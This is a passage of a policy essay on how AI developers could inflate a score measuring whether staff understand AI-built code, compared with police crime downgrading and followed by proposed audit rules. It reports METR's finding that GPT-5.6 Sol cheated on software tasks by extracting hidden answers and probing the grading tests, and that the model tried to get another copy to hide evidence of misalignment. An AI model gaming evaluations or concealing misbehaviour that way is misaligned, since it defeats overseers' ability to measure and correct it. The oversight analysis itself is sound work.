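The developer can truthfully say that its staff understand 200 more components than a year ago, and that the number of in-scope components nobody understands has fallen from 600 to 400. But the total number of components nobody understands, including those out of scope, has more than doubled.

These examples assume that the developer knows which components its staff can't explain. A police commander often knows which robberies he won't solve, but a manager may have only a vague idea of what his engineers would say in an examination. He doesn't need to know about each component, because the score, like a detection rate, rises whenever staff understand a smaller share of the excluded items than of the whole. Excluding 500 components at random would leave the score at about 40 per cent, but a rule that excludes scripts written by unattended agents would probably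 raise it. If staff understood 100 of the 500 excluded components, the score would rise to 300 out of 500, or 60 per cent, and whoever wrote the rule might not have intended the increase.

### Relabelling the work

Calling AI-written code human-written is the closest counterpart to recording a robbery as a theft. For example, an engineer might ask an AI system for a data filter, a program that selects the text a model will learn from. He then renames some variables, rewrites a few lines and submits the filter as his own. If he had rewritten most of it and thought through the rest, he could fairly claim to be the author.

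Chan and colleagues expect AI-generated work to be partly human-written in practice, and think companies may need to build systems to track who wrote which parts. They also suggest that researchers might understate how much AI contributed to important decisions, to protect their reputations. Engineers could have the same motive to understate AI's part in their code.

If the rule sets a numerical threshold, people can adjust their work to fall just below it. Suppose a file counts as AI-built when AI wrote at least 80 per cent of its lines. An engineer can take a 1,000-line file written entirely by AI out of the measure by rewriting 201 lines by hand, even if he changes only comments. Washington police officers exploited the same kind of rule when they valued stolen goods at $49.

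Excluding edited code could also lower the score, because people tend to understand code better after working on it. Suppose engineers had edited 300 of the original 1,000 components and understood 200 of those, along with 200 of the 700 they hadn't edited. Excluding the edited components would lower the score from 40 per cent to 29 per cent. Excluding edited code would raise the score only if most of the edits were superficial, or if managers used the "human-written" label mainly for components that nobody could explain.

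Parts of an AI model can be even harder to label. One example is a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. People may have designed the first version three years ago, and AI agents may since have replaced its training data and most of its code. The developer could call the reward model a human-built component with AI updates. That label would be reasonable if the original design still determined how the reward model worked, but the engineers who understood the first version might not understand the current one.

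A developer could instead admit that AI built a system but call it a prototype or an internal tool, and leave those categories out of the score. This resembles the use in Washington of endangerment with a firearm, an offense that the daily crime count leaves out. Engineers have good reasons to want such a category. Anthropic says its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have made. Few of these tools are likely to matter much, and an engineer who spent a day learning how a disposable chart worked would have less time for the code that trains the next model.

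But some internal tools matter a great deal. In the fictional audit that Bodkin and colleagues use to illustrate a failure, the software never leaves the company, but it chooses which version of a model other teams receive. They also point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not released to the public. Prototypes can become important too. A researcher may write a quick script to clean one dataset, and two years later every training run may depend on it, though it is still labeled "prototype".

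A boundary like this can exclude a lot of code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged. It estimated that the share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50 if all useful code counted, including scripts run only once.

Suppose the wider share was 80 per cent. For every 100 lines of merged code, of which AI wrote 50, there must then have been at least 150 lines of unmerged code, even if AI wrote all of it:

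(50 + 150) / (100 + 150) = 80%

By rough estimates, a comprehension score that covered only merged code would have left out at least three-quarters of AI-written lines. AI's share of the merged code has risen since. Most of the scripts were presumably not worth understanding. Redwood Research was criticising Anthropic's chief executive for overstating how much code AI wrote, and did not suggest that the company was hiding any.

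Research projects could be reclassified similarly. If only projects that AI "leads" on Anthropic's scale counted as AI-built, a manager could remove a project from the score by saying he directed it closely. He might sincerely believe this because he met the team every week. But calling the project AI-led or closely directed doesn't establish whether he understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition of "leads" requires a human to approve the output but not to understand it.

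### Leaving work off the list

Supervisors in Brooklyn told officers not to take some robbery reports. An AI developer could similarly leave abandoned experiments and agent runs unlogged, so that they aren't counted in the score.

Suppose that a researcher has agents try 40 changes to the way a model is trained, none of which really helps. If each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is

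1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The researcher studies the one change out of 40 that seems to work, logs it and forgets about the rest. He can explain it well, so this batch of experiments scores one out of one. If he had logged them all, it would have scored one out of 40. Leaving out the other runs also harms the research, because his colleagues can't tell that he picked the luckiest result of 40.

He may not have meant to hide anything. Most experiments fail, and researchers have always thrown away notes on the failures. AI agents make the problem larger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny describes a future stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people step in only when something looks wrong. No company would want its staff to study every run. It would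 need a rule for which runs to count, and the easiest is to count those that produced something the company kept.

A developer could also keep a whole project secret from its auditors. Bodkin and colleagues accept that covert research can escape their audits, but think a large project would be hard to hide because developers track who uses their computing power. Small experiments use little computing power, so this tracking is less likely to reveal them.

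A developer could do the equivalent of no-criming an offence by removing a component from the list after its team had failed to explain it. The failed check would show the developer which components to remove.

Reclassifying components as not AI-built is especially effective when the score comes from a sample. Suppose that auditors examine 50 of the 1,000 components and the staff can explain 20. The developer then reclassifies ten of the 30 failures, which leaves 20 out of 40, and reports a score of 50 per cent for all 1,000. To reach the same score by editing the full list, it would have had to exclude 200 components.

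Some removals from the list would be justified. A removed component might be a duplicate or belong to a supplier. The developer might also have switched it off because nobody understood it, which is a good response to a failed check. But an outsider who saw only the revised list couldn't tell whether the component was still in the product.

### Adding and grouping items

A developer can also raise the score without leaving anything out, much as English police officers raised detection rates by seeking out offences that they could easily solve. It could have AI agents make thousands of small changes that anyone can understand, such as correcting the spelling in error messages. To get from 40 to 80 per cent this way, it would need 2,000 of them:

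(400 + 2,000) / (1,000 + 2,000) = 80%

That is four times as many items as the developer would have to exclude for the same result, but AI makes small changes easy to produce. As Redwood Research observed, people can use AI to generate large amounts of code with very little value.

Small changes can also be worth making. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude, supervised by one engineer, made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. If the engineer could explain all the fixes, a developer could defensibly count them as 800 understood items or as one. Added to the 1,000 components in the example, 800 items would raise the score from 40 to 67 per cent, while one item would leave it almost unchanged.

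Grouping works in the opposite direction, as when English officers recorded several car break-ins as one offence. If a developer grouped the 600 components that nobody understood into 100 larger systems and kept counting the other 400 separately, it would again score 400 out of 500. Grouping components that work together is often reasonable, and Bodkin and colleagues treat hundreds of code changes as one contribution if they serve one purpose. But grouping only the components that staff can't explain inflates the score.

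| Way of reaching 80 per cent | Items understood | Items counted | Original components nobody understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude 500 components | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Group 600 components into 100 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Add 2,000 trivial changes | 2,400 | 3,000 | 600 |

### How far can a classification rule move a result?

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on the treatment of doubtful cases. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

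The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR then had to decide how to score the runs in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
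| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same set of runs. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. The test has few long tasks, which makes the estimates less stable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks.

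This shows that the result was sensitive to a rule, but it is not an example of gaming, because METR was evaluating another organisation's model, published all three figures and said which method it normally used. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

A comprehension score is a simple percentage, so it could not move as far. Suppose auditors examine 100 components. The staff explain 40 and fail to explain 40. They answer correctly about the other 20, but the auditors suspect the staff are reading those answers from an AI assistant. The score is 40 per cent if these 20 count as failures, 50 per cent if the auditors discard them and 60 per cent if they count as passes. If the pass mark were 50 per cent, this choice would determine whether the developer passed.

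Other rules make hardly any difference. When Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces of AI-written code in open-source projects, they estimated that AI had contributed to 16.83 per cent of the submitted changes if they counted ambiguous traces, and 16.72 per cent if they required firmer evidence. So before critics dismiss a score because of a disputed rule, they need to recalculate it under the alternative and see how much it changes.

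### How good is the comparison with the police?

The strongest reason to expect similar behaviour is that an AI developer, like a police force, would keep the records, classify the cases and be held responsible for the result. Developers already supply most of the evidence about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

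Under the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, a failed audit would halt releases. A comprehension score that could do the same would also put developers under pressure, because a research manager might have to hold back his product while competitors released theirs. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers might gradually weaken the audits to stay ahead of competitors.

But AI developers don't face this pressure yet, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires a frontier developer to show that its staff understand their work before it can continue. By the time the retired officers described what they had seen, New York's commanders had been answering for their crime figures for years, but nobody has observed an AI developer in that position.

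At present, companies have more reason to exaggerate how much AI builds than to understate it, while police commanders have no comparable reason to exaggerate robberies. TechSpot describes a contest for bragging rights over AI-written code, in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has claimed "90%-plus". A company that told investors that AI wrote 90 per cent of its code would find it awkward to tell an auditor that only 30 per cent of its components were AI-built. It could still defend both figures by using a broad definition for the first and a narrow one for the second, so an auditor would have to ask how it calculated each.

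Developers also have their own reasons to want an accurate measure. Code that nobody understands is hard to repair. Police commanders had a similar reason to want accurate crime figures, since a commander with false ones may send officers to the wrong streets. That need didn't stop downgrading, but it may have limited it.

Software can preserve better evidence of how it was made than a crime report does of the crime. If an officer leaves a knife out of his report of an assault, there may be no other record of the knife. AI agents produce detailed logs, and Chan and colleagues think these could make agents' work easier to audit than a person's. Some coding tools also add a note to each change that AI helped write it.

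These records have gaps, though. Programmers often combine several changes into one before merging them, to keep the project's history tidy, and Bodkin and colleagues note that this can erase the labels. Some tools, including a version of OpenAI's Codex, add no label by default. The remaining clues vary in reliability. When the only sign of AI was a separate working copy of the code with a name beginning with "copilot/", Bodkin and colleagues could confirm that AI was involved in 98 per cent of the cases they sampled. For names beginning with "claude/", they could confirm it in only 42 per cent, because people choose such names too. A company that controls its own tools could keep much better records than these open-source projects if it wanted to.

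People's understanding of a component can also change after it is finished. The only engineer who understood it may leave, or a colleague may learn how it works a month after approving it. The developer therefore has to choose a date on which to measure understanding. Crime statistics involve no real equivalent of this choice, because what happened in a robbery doesn't change afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues would test what people understood when they approved the work. When an expert leaves, they suggest giving the remaining team about two months to learn an important system if the team wants to keep working on it.

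### Work without victims, labels without people

Crime victims make it harder for the police to hide crimes. A woman whose handbag disappears can tell her insurer or a survey interviewer even if the police record nothing. Customers probably won't notice, though, if a developer leaves a component off its list of AI-built components. They may see that a product has failed, but they can't tell whether anyone at the company understood the part that broke.

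The nearest equivalent to a crime victim is probably the engineer who has to repair a mislabelled component. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". An engineer in that position might discover that a component labelled "human-written" had no human author who could explain it. But the engineer works for the company whose score is at stake, and may never see the label. Mislabelling is therefore harder to detect than the downgrading of crimes, which have victims, even if it is no more likely to occur.

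AI systems may also do the classifying. A commander who wants robberies recorded as thefts needs many officers to comply, and one of them may be taping him. A developer could have a single model label all of its work, as Anthropic did when it used its own models to rate research for its automation index. Hopes of promotion wouldn't influence the model's labels, which would probably be more consistent than those of hundreds of engineers. But the developer would write the model's instructions. Changing "mostly written by AI" to "written by AI without significant human input" could move thousands of components out of scope in an afternoon, without anyone having to pressure an engineer. Unlike an order given aloud at a roll call, the change would leave a written record.

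A model could also produce a biased score without any such instruction. Anthropic's index draws partly on Slack messages, and people probably write fewer messages about work they hardly looked at and don't understand. If a comprehension score took its list of projects from similar records, it could miss the work that agents did with the least supervision. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's index has this problem.

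Anthropic says other labs could reproduce its index with their own data and have third parties validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Outside validation would help if the validators read a sample of the work themselves. If they only ran the same model on the same records, they would probably get much the same labels, including the wrong ones.

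The model that classifies the code may also be biased towards one answer. METR reports that OpenAI's internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not want). These incidents don't show that AI systems mislabel who wrote a piece of code, but they do mean that a developer using one model to classify another's work should check some of the labels by hand.

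## What rules would make such reclassification difficult or visible?

Six rules would make it harder for a developer to raise its comprehension score by reclassifying work, or at least let outsiders see the change. Nobody has tried them on such a score, so the case for them rests mainly on what went wrong in police forces. No current law or company pledge defines AI-built work. Illinois's new audit law could help enforce a definition, but only if a developer had adopted one itself.

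### What to count and what to publish

A developer should count all AI-built work unless it can justify leaving something out. The police in England and Wales are supposed to treat victims' reports this way, and many crimes went unrecorded because officers demanded proof first. An engineer who wants to exclude a data filter should likewise have to show that nothing important depends on it. This takes time, because somebody has to list and explain exclusions that nobody may ever examine. The explanations can also become empty. English police closed many incidents with a poor explanation or none, and engineers could learn to type "internal prototype" without thinking. An auditor should therefore watch how much work is excluded as well as the reasons given, much as Bodkin and colleagues propose that a review board watch how often auditors drop a planned audit.

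The developer should also publish how much it excludes under each heading, which Washington's police don't do in their daily crime count. If a developer's AI-built components fall from 1,000 to 500 while its "internal prototypes" rise from 50 to 550, anyone can ask what happened. But competitors might learn something about how the company does research from these numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive metrics only to auditors or government officials, which would protect the company but leave the public unable to check. The published counts would also omit any agent run that nobody logged.

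Publishing counts beside percentages takes little effort. An English police force could raise its detection rate by leaving out unsolved burglaries, and the rate alone wouldn't reveal the omission. An AI developer could likewise report that the share of components its staff understand rose from 40 to 80 per cent. If the counts went from 400 of 1,000 to 400 of 500, publishing them would show that the staff understand no more components than before. Counts can still mislead if the developer groups 600 components into 100, so it could also publish the lines of code and computing time behind the counted and excluded items, since grouping doesn't change those totals.

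Counts should also separate audits of randomly chosen work from audits of work that looked suspicious, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend. Suppose that teams pass 90 per cent of random audits and 50 per cent of audits of suspicious work. In one quarter the auditors do 10 random audits and 20 of suspicious work, and 19 of the 30 teams pass (63 per cent). In the next they do 20 random audits and 10 of suspicious work, and 23 teams pass (77 per cent). The combined pass rate has risen by 13 points, although understanding hasn't changed.

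Developers should fix their definitions before anyone knows the results. In Washington, a senior officer decided by telephone how to classify a shooting, when everyone involved could tell how the decision would affect the count. A developer should decide in advance which work is in scope, on what date it measures understanding, and how it scores doubtful answers and meetings that never take place. But AI tools change quickly, so a rule about files that an engineer "edited" may make little sense a year later, if engineers have stopped opening files. Fixing definitions early also doesn't stop a developer from choosing lenient ones.

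When a definition changes, the developer should recalculate its past figures. Otherwise a change in the rule looks like a change in understanding, just as better recording in England and Wales looked like more crime. Recalculation is harder for a comprehension score than for most statistics, because a developer can relabel old components from its logs but can't test what an engineer understood two years ago. If the new definition adds components that nobody tested at the time, the developer has no past results for them.

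The developer could avoid this problem by using both definitions for one quarter. Suppose the old definition gives 50 per cent and the new one gives 62 per cent that quarter. If the new definition gives 65 per cent the next quarter, readers can see that 12 points of the 15-point increase came from the change of definition and three from something else. The auditors would have to examine more work during the overlap.

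Finally, the people who classify the work should not answer to the people being scored. New York's first reviewers of a crime report worked under the commander whose figures it would affect, and Washington closed the unit that had checked crime classifications from outside the patrol chain of command. A research manager with a release to ship shouldn't decide whether a component is a prototype. Independent classifiers are expensive because they need enough expertise to follow the work and access to confidential code. Outside classifiers may also depend on the company for money or access.

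Auditors may also have too little time to check a company's labels. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Auditors in that position might accept the company's labels unchecked.

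### Is a redefinition honest?

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change what they count. Disposable scripts, for example, may be both unimportant and poorly understood, so a higher score after excluding them isn't proof of gaming.

A better test is whether the developer applies its stated reason consistently. Suppose it says it excludes disposable scripts, and auditors find 300 components that fit this description, 100 of which staff understand. If the developer excluded all 300, its explanation is believable even though the score went up. If it excluded 180 of the 200 that no staff understand but only 10 of the 100 that staff do understand, disposability was probably not the real reason.

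Auditors can also check whether the company treats the work as its label implies. Engineers can delete a real prototype without breaking anything. If the company backs up a "prototype", pays somebody to keep it running and uses it to choose which model to release, the label is wrong.

The timing of a change is weaker evidence, because companies often revise their methods before a review for innocent reasons. Still, a new definition deserves scrutiny if it lifts a score from 78 to 81 per cent just before a review with a pass mark of 80. A developer is easier to believe if it announced the change six months earlier, before it had the results.

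The direction of several changes is better evidence of gaming than the direction of one. If each change were as likely to lower the score as to raise it, five in a row would all raise it only about 3 per cent of the time. But honest changes may also tend to go one way, since a company that starts with a very broad definition will mostly find things to remove from it.

None of these tests shows whether a manager put a component in the wrong category by mistake or on purpose. Auditors can still correct the score, because the misclassification distorts it equally either way.

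### Defining work by its purpose and effect

Bodkin and colleagues' audits cover "contributions", which avoids having to define AI-built work. A contribution is a meaningful unit of research and development that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and has a person or team accountable for it. They define it by its purpose and effect, "not by the size or how it is produced".

This blocks several ways of gaming the score. An engineer can't improve it by rewriting 201 lines of an AI-written file or submitting a data filter under his own name, because the filter affects the next model whoever wrote it. Calling a tool "internal" doesn't exclude it either. The word "beliefs" also covers experiments whose code a researcher has since deleted, if the company drew conclusions from them.

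The drawback is that the score now also covers human-built work, which staff probably understand better. Suppose staff understand 450 of a developer's 500 human-built contributions and 200 of its 500 AI-built ones. The overall score is 65 per cent, but the score for AI-built work is only 40 per cent. To show that difference, the developer has to publish separate scores, which again requires labelling each contribution as human-built or AI-built.

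But publishing the total as well makes relabelling much easier to spot. Suppose the developer relabels 100 AI-built contributions that nobody understands as human-built.

| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-built | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Human-built | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 600 (75%) |
| All contributions | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |

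The AI-built score improves, but the human-built score falls sharply and the total doesn't change. Readers would want to know why engineers suddenly seemed to understand their own code less well.

People could still dispute what makes one contribution. Under the proposed audits, one critical gap in understanding is enough to fail. Suppose that a training system has ten parts, and that the team has a 5 per cent chance of a critical gap in each, independently of the others. If the auditors treat the parts as ten contributions, 95 per cent will pass on average. If they treat the whole system as one, its chance of passing is

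0.95¹⁰ = 60%

A developer would therefore want to split up the systems its staff understand and lump together the parts it expects to fail. Bodkin and colleagues have the auditors identify the contributions, which removes the easiest way to do this. The auditors would still need a consistent rule. They might count one contribution for each decision the company already records, such as approving a new dataset, but managers could then start combining approvals.

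"Meaningful" is also open to dispute. A researcher who tries 40 changes to a training method and keeps the best might say, and could easily believe, that the other 39 changed nobody's beliefs. He would be wrong, because 39 failures ought to make everyone less confident in the one success. Scope rules also don't help with experiments that the auditors never hear about. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to see code repositories, project plans and the allocation of computing power for themselves, which would let them look for work missing from the company's own list.

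### An audit of the exclusions

Suppose a developer reports that its staff understand 400 of 500 components, or 80 per cent, and that it excluded another 500. Auditors take a random sample of 100 excluded components. They decide that 40 of these should have been counted, and find that staff understand four of the 40.

Each sampled component stands for five on the list, so about 200 of the 500 exclusions belong in scope and staff understand about 20 of those. The corrected score is

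(400 + 20) / (500 + 200) = 420 / 700 = 60%

The sample is large enough to show that 80 per cent was much too high. Allowing for chance, the true score is probably between 56 and 64 per cent, if the original 400 are right. The auditors should test some of those as well, because a developer that was too quick to exclude cases may also have been too lenient in awarding passes.

Auditors could decide whether 100 components belong in scope with fairly little work, but finding out whether anyone understands 40 of them would take about 1,800 hours at the rate of the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose. (A single component may need less work than one of the contributions in that pilot.) If the auditors checked only the classification, they would know that about 200 components were missing from the score but not how many of those staff understood. The true score could be anywhere from 400 out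 of 700 (57 per cent) to 600 out of 700 (86 per cent). That range is too wide to settle whether 80 per cent was fair, so the auditors would have to test whether staff understood at least some of the components.

A smaller sample is enough to find out whether the exclusions contain errors at all. The formula is the same as for finding a failed comprehension audit. If 5 per cent of the exclusions are wrong, the chance that 59 random draws find at least one error is

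1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95%

Fifty-eight draws fall just short. (For a list of only 500, slightly fewer would do, because the auditors never draw the same component twice.)

If the auditors draw 59 and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the exclusions are errors. That still allows for 24 wrong exclusions out of 500. If nobody understood any of those 24, the score would fall from 80 to 76 per cent, which matters little unless the pass mark is close. If the auditors do find an error, they have only a rough idea of how many the list contains, and they should draw a larger sample.

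The calculation works only if the auditors choose the sample themselves. A company that chose its own sample could hand over 59 well-documented exclusions and pass the test every year. New York's police reportedly chose the precincts for the 2013 committee's interviews.

### What the law and the companies' pledges would support

The most useful law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

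The Act doesn't define AI-built work or require anyone to measure understanding. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, which include following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could put a comprehension score in that framework, along with the rule for which components the score covers. The auditor could then reasonably ask to see the excluded components, and the company would have to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But the Act doesn't specify whether redefining "prototype" would be a material change, and a developer that left comprehension out of its framework could change the definition without raising that question.

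The penalties are modest. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue, and $3 million for later ones. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A manager who had excluded 500 components on arguable grounds might well rely on that exception.

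Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's compulsory audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as otherwise very similar in scope and substance, and all three require companies to publish a framework and comply with it. A Californian regulator could therefore hold a developer to a definition in its own framework, but without a compulsory audit the regulator might never learn that the developer had departed from it.

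Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice. Access to a model also doesn't include the records of how people and AI systems built it. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. That protects someone supervising a finished system, such as a hospital employee, but doesn't test whether the engineers who made the system understand it.

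In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which may give auditors more to examine. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

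METR could probably find out much about work that Anthropic had left out of a comprehension score. But the arrangement doesn't let METR see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Bodkin and colleagues would expect staff to understand architecture deeply, and an auditor with METR's access couldn't fully test that understanding. Anthropic has understandable commercial reasons for the restriction, but confidentiality could keep an auditor from checking work even if the scope rule included it.

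OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Their assignments are narrower than the September pledge suggested. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. Neither assignment covers whether staff understand AI-built work.

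OpenAI also influences whom the assessors talk to. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet. Auditors checking exclusions might learn most from an engineer who had just repaired a mislabelled component, but that engineer is unlikely to be on the pre-approved list.

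OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). If an auditor of human understanding had the same right, it could tell the public that it had not seen the excluded work, even if it couldn't say what that work was.

### Would a broad scope rule produce only paperwork?

A developer might object that counting almost everything would require so many forms that its staff would fill them in without thinking. The burden could be large. If a company excluded 100,000 agent runs a month and an engineer spent two minutes justifying each one, the justifications would take about 3,300 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 20 people. Writing them would not help the engineers understand more code, and would leave them less time to read it.

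Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that the standard checks whether management processes exist but does not address what staff understand. Audits of a comprehension score could likewise fail to show what staff understand if auditors checked only that every exclusion came with a reason.

The objection is strong against explaining every item, but it has little force against counting every item, because software can log agent runs automatically. A developer can give one reason for a whole category, such as "experiments whose results nobody used". Auditors can then sample 59 runs from each category. At 15 minutes per run, this takes about 15 hours per category, however many runs it contains. They would reserve the long interviews for a few important pieces of work.

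Exclusions could also expire automatically. A script might stay out of scope until a released model or another team's work depended on it, and then the developer would have to count it. Software can trace many of these dependencies without engineers having to report them. But it can't easily detect when a researcher chooses how to train the next model based on a chart he remembers from last month.

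In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less blindly on automation. Bodkin and colleagues infer from this that the prospect of an audit would encourage researchers to understand their work. That is plausible for an oral examination, where an engineer has to explain his code to an expert, but less so for a form he expects nobody to read.
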